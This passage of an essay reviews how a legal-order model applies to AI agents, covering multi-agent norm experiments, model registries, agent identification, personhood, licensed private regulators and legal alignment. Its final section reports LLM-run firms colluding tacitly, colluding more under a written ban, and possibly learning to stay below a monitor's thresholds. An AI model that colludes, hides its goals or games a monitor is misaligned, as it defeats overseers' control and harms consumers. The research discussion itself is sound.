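The Altar project makes the rule visible. In the experiment in *Altared Environments*, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colors. A berry is worth 1 point, or 2 if it is the agent's favorite color. Half the agents prefer red and half green. Berries ripen faster the more one color dominates, so everyone gains if the group settles on a single color, but planting earns nothing and each agent would rather leave it to others. Agents can also zap one another, which costs the target 10 points. The experiment compared three conditions:

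- With free zapping, there was no rule, and zapping neither cost the zapper anything nor earned a reward.
- With a hidden rule, zapping an agent that had not planted red earned a net 10 points, and zapping one that had planted red lost 10.
- With the altar, the payments were the same, but a patch in the middle of the map displayed the approved color to any agent that stepped on it.

Agents without a rule never settled on a color. In both of the other conditions, more than 95% of the berries ended up one color, so agents did not need the altar to settle on one. The altar helped with enforcement afterward. Agents with the altar kept punishing those who stopped planting, and earned more from berries after subtracting what they lost to zaps. Agents with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing, and some of them stopped planting or planted other colors.

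The altar is a classification institution as the 2012 model defines it, but agents gain by punishing correctly, whereas buyers in the model lose by joining a boycott. The altar also stayed red throughout training, so the agents may have learned to zap anything that wasn't red without consulting the altar. The draft leaves for later a test of whether they would follow an altar that changed color. Hadfield still listed the Altar project among her works in progress in June 2026.

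Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, used agents built on the language model GPT-4. A newcomer joins a farming village where one or more chieftains announce at the start of each round which of five fruits to harvest. The newcomer has to find out which chieftain, if any, the villagers obey. One version of the newcomer has a normative module, an added component that assesses whether the villagers would criticize each possible action and whether a given chieftain would. The module then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the villagers'.

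When all the villagers followed one chieftain among several, the newcomer with the module picked the approved fruit at least 90% of the time, while the newcomer without it often failed to settle on that fruit. In another test, the only chieftain called for apples and everyone ignored him. With one villager to learn from, the newcomer with the module wrongly obeyed the chieftain, but with five villagers it almost stopped picking apples. The newcomer without the module kept picking them despite the criticism.

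The 2012 model assumes that everyone knows which institution is authoritative, so this experiment addresses a question outside the model. It provides little evidence about why people enforce rules, because the villagers followed fixed scripts, they lost nothing by criticizing, and the benefit of harvesting the same fruit existed only in the instructions. Sarkar and colleagues ran each trial three times and acknowledge that they did not examine the incentives to punish.

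Another group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had agents learn norms without an institution. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents assume that most others share some set of norms and infer its content from the compliance and violations they see. The agents quickly learned rules for managing resources and paying for useful work. An institution is therefore not always necessary for learning norms, at least where behavior is easy to observe.

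### Language models in 2026

Silly rules are a hard test for a system trained on principles, because no principle leads to them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used 48 arbitrary norms to test whether language models can discover such rules for themselves. Some norms concerned form, such as writing more than 400 words, and others required a made-up word, such as "brimble" for "because." A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by debating with two other models. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed the norm. Otherwise they replied only "No response."

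A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates failed to learn the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. This approach also failed with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added normative modules of several designs, which could call on a more powerful model to rewrite the newcomer's message. The modules helped considerably, but results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model the module used.

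The most telling failure came when the other models also had habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the habits were to include a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish." The module treated all four as required in every message. Modules that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied the habits somewhat less, but versions that followed the norm better generally copied more of the habits too, even when the experiment penalized copying. Human children also imitate pointless actions, but less when the action has a downside or another explanation.

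This directly tests normative competence, and the AI models did poorly at the central step, tracing a punishment to its cause. They also lacked the help that Hadfield and Weingast's 2012 model provides, because no institution announced the norm. The two established models refused because their designers had set them to, and refusing lost them nothing that the experiment measured.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that Hadfield also coauthored, reports an experiment in which agents could actually choose whether to punish. Agents meet in pairs, and no pair meets twice. One agent can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent switches roles at its next meeting, so a donor with a good reputation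 can expect to receive.

An agent that always gives, and receives in return, loses c now, gains b next period, loses c again the period after, and so on. This stream is worth (δb − c)/(1 − δ²) today. An agent that refuses once and never receives again earns zero. Giving is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, δ needs to be only 0.2. As in the boycott game, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody gives, regardless of the gossip.

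Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight language models. They set δ at 0.99 and told the agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The table shows the share of times donors gave.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
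| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the others gave it less and less as complaints accumulated. This is decentralized collective punishment, but unlike the buyers who boycott a seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the punishers don't give up a beneficial trade. A donor who refuses keeps the gift, and the only harm it might suffer is a bad review from the agent it refused.

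A classification institution would help with that possible bad review, since nobody in this game can rule on whether a refusal was justified. Each recipient judges the donor in its own words. Another test suggests that cooperation depends heavily on a shared standard. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Agreeing that 1 means good is easy because no agent has a reason to prefer the opposite convention, but the buyers in the 2012 model have to accept a standard that serves some of them better than others.

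## Legal institutions for AI agents, and the objections

An AI agent that predicts well what a community punishes still needs institutions whose decisions it can find and use in time. Courts can take months, and software may have trouble interpreting their decisions. Hadfield therefore proposes new legal infrastructure, her term for the rules, institutions and processes through which a society makes and applies law. Agents would use part of it to learn how a community classifies conduct. The rest would help governments and courts identify AI systems, hold somebody responsible for them and shut them off if necessary.

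### Institutions that software can consult

In her FAR.AI talk, Hadfield compared these digital institutions to an adapter for a plug that doesn't fit. Her list included collections of classified examples, shared models and online services that classify conduct on request. If an official wants a supplier dropped, the retailer's purchasing agent in the Knight Institute paper could send the facts to such a service and get an answer before acting.

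Hadfield wants to adapt the trial jury, in which twelve members of the public decide whether someone's conduct was acceptable, into citizen juries whose verdicts would be used in aligning AI systems. Jurors would judge on behalf of a community, whereas the people who compare answers for RLHF follow a developer's instructions. She was still considering how to do this at the scale AI would require.

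Under the 2012 model, a digital service that quickly answers AI agents' legal questions would have authority only if everyone expected everyone else to follow its answers. If two services disagreed, agents would have to guess what others would punish. A confidential answer to one agent would cause a similar problem, because nobody else could learn from it. Digital institutions would therefore have to publish their reasoning, and someone would have to settle conflicts between them.

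### Registering models

Governments know little about the most advanced AI models because developers keep most of the details secret. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for these frontier models. Hadfield (2026) describes the scheme in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a *PNAS* article. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, where the data came from, what tests the developer ran and what it knows about the risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and was based on the limit of the government's knowledge rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

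Customers would do much of the enforcement. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work, and the state would penalize buyers who didn't. Officials would also have what Hadfield calls an off-switch. If they discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it.

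As in the boycott model, a public classification coordinates refusals by many separate buyers, but their motive is different. In the boycott game, a buyer gives up 20 to preserve future protection, and only if the common logic covers enough of that buyer's own grievances. Under the registry, a buyer refuses to avoid a fine. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, a buyer does better to give up a gain of 20 than to risk a fine above 200, whatever other buyers do. The fine solves the free-rider problem that the 2012 model left open, but it also stops buyers from withholding their help from a registry that serves them badly.

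The off-switch works best when customers reach a model through its developer's servers, where software could check the registration at every use. A company that downloads a model and runs it privately is harder to monitor. Hadfield left open whether to cover such private use, noting that downloadable models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4. Downloadable models have since come much closer to the most advanced ones, so the size difference she noted is less reassuring now.

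Hadfield's article says that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI, although China already registers algorithms and chatbots. New York has since created one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the act requires large frontier developers to file details of their ownership and three points of contact, and to share the cost of administering the law. Another provision is aimed at anyone who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current filing. According to Wiley's alert, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

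New York's filing identifies the company for officials to contact. Hadfield's registry would also collect technical information about each model, and customers would help enforce it.

### Finding the person behind an agent

Registering agents helps courts more than regulators. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to sign contracts with suppliers and warehouses. If it broke a contract with a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue. Companies solve this problem by registering an address and a person who accepts legal papers.

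Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system for registering AI agents, which came out of a workshop in August 2026. An agent's owner links it to a responsible person or company at an independent registry, and the agent receives an identifier that works like a license plate. Strangers can't read the owner's name from it, but they can ask the registry to trace it. A separate profile records which model the agent runs on and what it is allowed to do. A shop could ignore all this for a small purchase, while a bank could require it for a large transfer. The system would also have to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves.

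The workshop's design needs no new law, and checking an identifier is optional. The weakness of this approach, according to Hadfield's *PNAS* article, is that a private scheme can govern only its own members. A bystander harmed by an agent that never joined could not trace the people behind it. To encourage joining, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach suggests in *Agents, Inc* offering registered agents limited liability, which would cap what the people behind them can lose. Courts could lift the cap as a backstop.

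### Does an agent have anything to lose?

Deterrence is a harder problem than identification. The seller in the boycott model behaves well because it wants to keep earning profits, but an agent that owns nothing has no future profits to lose. One response is legal personhood, which in this debate means that an agent could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings or moral standing.

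Hadfield suspects that the law will eventually treat AI agents as legal persons, for the same reason it treats corporations that way. A supplier can sue a corporation and seize its assets without tracking down every shareholder. She adds that agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also treats personhood as a practical tool, a bundle of rights and duties that can create a target for sanctions. Legislators have started to consider the idea. By August 2026, Argentina's Congress had a bill for companies owned by people and run by AI agents, and Delaware had introduced a similar proposal.

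The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she points out that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. She tests five existing liability doctrines against three situations and finds that all five fail when nobody can identify the developer or the deployer. She argues that personhood alone would not help, because it would give the plaintiff a defendant to name but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent. Her alternative combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension, so that the chain of responsibility always ends with a human.

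Rajagopalan has the better argument on deterrence. Seizing an agent's money can compensate a victim, but it changes behavior only if the agent's training makes it avoid such losses or if its owner cares about them. An owner who can leave the liabilities with a poorly funded agent has less reason to be careful. Hadfield and her coauthors acknowledged this risk in August 2026 and said that personhood might not be needed for accountability. Gervais and Nay similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that rules for attributing an agent's conduct can serve the practical purposes of personhood. Hadfield's requirement of assets or insurance meets part of Rajagopalan's objection, and Hadfield and Rajagopalan both want registration and a power to suspend. They differ mainly on whether an agent should ever be able to be sued in its own name.

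### Licensed private regulators

Registration would identify AI agents to officials, but someone must still write the rules. Governments often lack the technical knowledge, and industry bodies have no mandate to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a middle course in *Regulatory Markets*. Jack Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every company in the field must hire one. The regulators devise the tests and technical requirements, and compete for clients on cost and efficiency. A regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcomes can lose its license.

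In one example, the outcome is high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons, even if users attacked its safeguards with the best methods known. A panel of experts would decide which testing companies met that standard, and developers would have to hire one of them. At present, such testing depends on what developers agree to. Hadfield and Clark note, for example, that in 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study how its systems might speed up work on biological weapons. Licensing would let the government decide how much testing is enough.

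Private regulators could also work across borders. One might check facial-recognition systems by auditing the training data, another by auditing results, and a third by asking panels of people whether test cases look fair. A country that distrusted the panels could license only the other two regulators. Countries would not have to agree on a single standard, and a company could enter several markets under one regulator.

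Hadfield and Clark raise the most obvious objection themselves: companies would choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and no liability for mistaken ratings, failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. Hadfield and Clark reply that a regulator caught cheating would lose all its business, that rivals would have reason to expose it, and that watching five or ten regulators is easier than watching a thousand companies. Hadfield adds in her *PNAS* article that industry is probably no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and may be less likely to. This defence rests on reasoning about incentives, without data from a working market.

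The plan looks weakest for frontier models. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a type of AI. With so few clients, there might be only one or two regulators, and a government would hesitate to close one. Measuring outcomes is also difficult. Officials can count car accidents, but they can't wait for a biological attack to find out that a regulator's tests were poor, so they would have to judge the tests directly. That takes much of the expertise that governments lack, and Hadfield and Clark proposed the plan because of that lack. They accept that governments would still need to hire more technical experts.

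### Whose institutions?

All these proposals depend on human institutions deserving AI's support and continuing to deserve it. At the FAR.AI talk, a listener doubted that they would continue to. Institutions now have to act through people, who can resist or rebel when an institution goes badly wrong. If AI agents take over these people's work, institutions may gradually stop doing what people want, and whoever controls the most agents may gain power. The listener cited historical research suggesting that when new technology made institutions less dependent on the population, they often became worse for people.

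Hadfield answered that AI can be aligned with institutions without having a role in them, just as an agent can obey a court without sitting on the jury. She would start with institutions run by humans. She also conceded that corporations are a cautionary example, since American law gave them speech rights that let them influence politics with money. Agents that run businesses might one day seek representation too.

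Hadfield's answer deals with voting and judging, but punishment is also a form of participation, and she wants agents to help with it. In the 2012 model, an institution has to serve the people whose help it needs to punish wrongdoers. It can neglect others, such as a peasant whose boycott isn't needed. If software carried out most boycotts automatically, institutions could neglect ordinary people too, even if every judge were still human. Keeping people in charge of agents' decisions to punish would reduce this risk, but it would also give up some of the speed that makes agents useful.

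Institutions can also be unjust to begin with. An agent aligned with a segregated town would help enforce segregation. Hadfield agreed that terrible value systems exist, but called them a human problem, and said that researchers who install their own idea of good values are acting undemocratically. This reply is persuasive where people can change their institutions by voting, but much weaker under a dictatorship, where obeying the institutions is no more democratic than installing the researchers' values.

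The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people, and so weaken the institutions that democracy depends on. Hadfield also expects AI to disrupt legal systems, which is why she wants new infrastructure. But a digital institution could add to the damage. If agents settle most doubts by asking a service to predict a court's ruling, fewer disputes will reach the court, and the service will have fewer new rulings to learn from. Citizen juries would help if they decided new cases rather than only checking old predictions.

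### Following the law itself

A narrower approach is to have AI systems follow existing law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Hadfield is a coauthor, and the survey cites the 2012 model, so the approach is partly a complement to hers. It has three strands:

- AI systems would obey the rules that would bind a person in the same position. An agent selling a product would not lie about it, whether or not fraud law formally applies to software.
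- They would use lawyers' methods, such as reasoning from past cases, to interpret vague instructions.
- Designers would borrow legal structures, such as an employee's duty to ask for clarification when instructions are unclear.

None of this requires giving AI agents legal personhood. Law's main advantage over a company's list of principles is that legislatures and courts make it in public, through procedures citizens can influence. The emphasis on legitimate, democratic lawmaking also partly answers the objection that institutions can be unjust, although democracies pass unjust laws too.

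Designers would still have to choose which country's law applies when the user, the server and the victim are in different places. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, don't transfer easily to software. The law also gives little guidance on many of the customs that interest Hadfield, and Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other methods should supplement. Two systems may both reason like lawyers and still disagree, so legal methods of interpretation do not replace a court.

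### Sanctions from outside

Another approach relies much less on what an AI system has learned to value. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training cannot guarantee good behavior, because a capable system may develop its own goals and hide them. They propose monitoring agents and penalizing violations enough to make them unprofitable. The basic condition is that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must at least equal the gain. If collusion brings an extra 100 per round and monitoring catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200.

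A companion paper with the same main title tests the idea in a simulated market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms, each run by a language model, choose how much to produce of two goods. Prices fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude without exchanging a word if each concentrates on one good and leaves the other to its rival. The experiment used three models, in matching and mixed pairs, and compared three conditions with 90 runs each:

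- In the first condition, the firms simply tried to maximize profit.
- In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion.
- In the third, a program watched output and market shares for signs of collusion, and a controller issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn their way back to good standing.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
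|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban than without it. Monitoring and fines reduced the average collusion score in all six pairings. But the ban was only text in the models' instructions, so its failure is weak evidence about constitutional AI, which trains a model on its principles. The lower scores may also partly reflect some firms learning to stay below the monitor's thresholds, because the monitor and the collusion score used the same two measures, market concentration and specialization. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

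The rules were public and their enforcement changed behavior, as in Hadfield and Weingast's definition of legal order, but the experiment does not test the 2012 model's explanation of why people punish. The controller imposed all 427 fines and 12 suspensions automatically. An equation that turned output into prices represented the customers, so they could not boycott anyone, and neither firm had to decide whether punishing the other was worthwhile.
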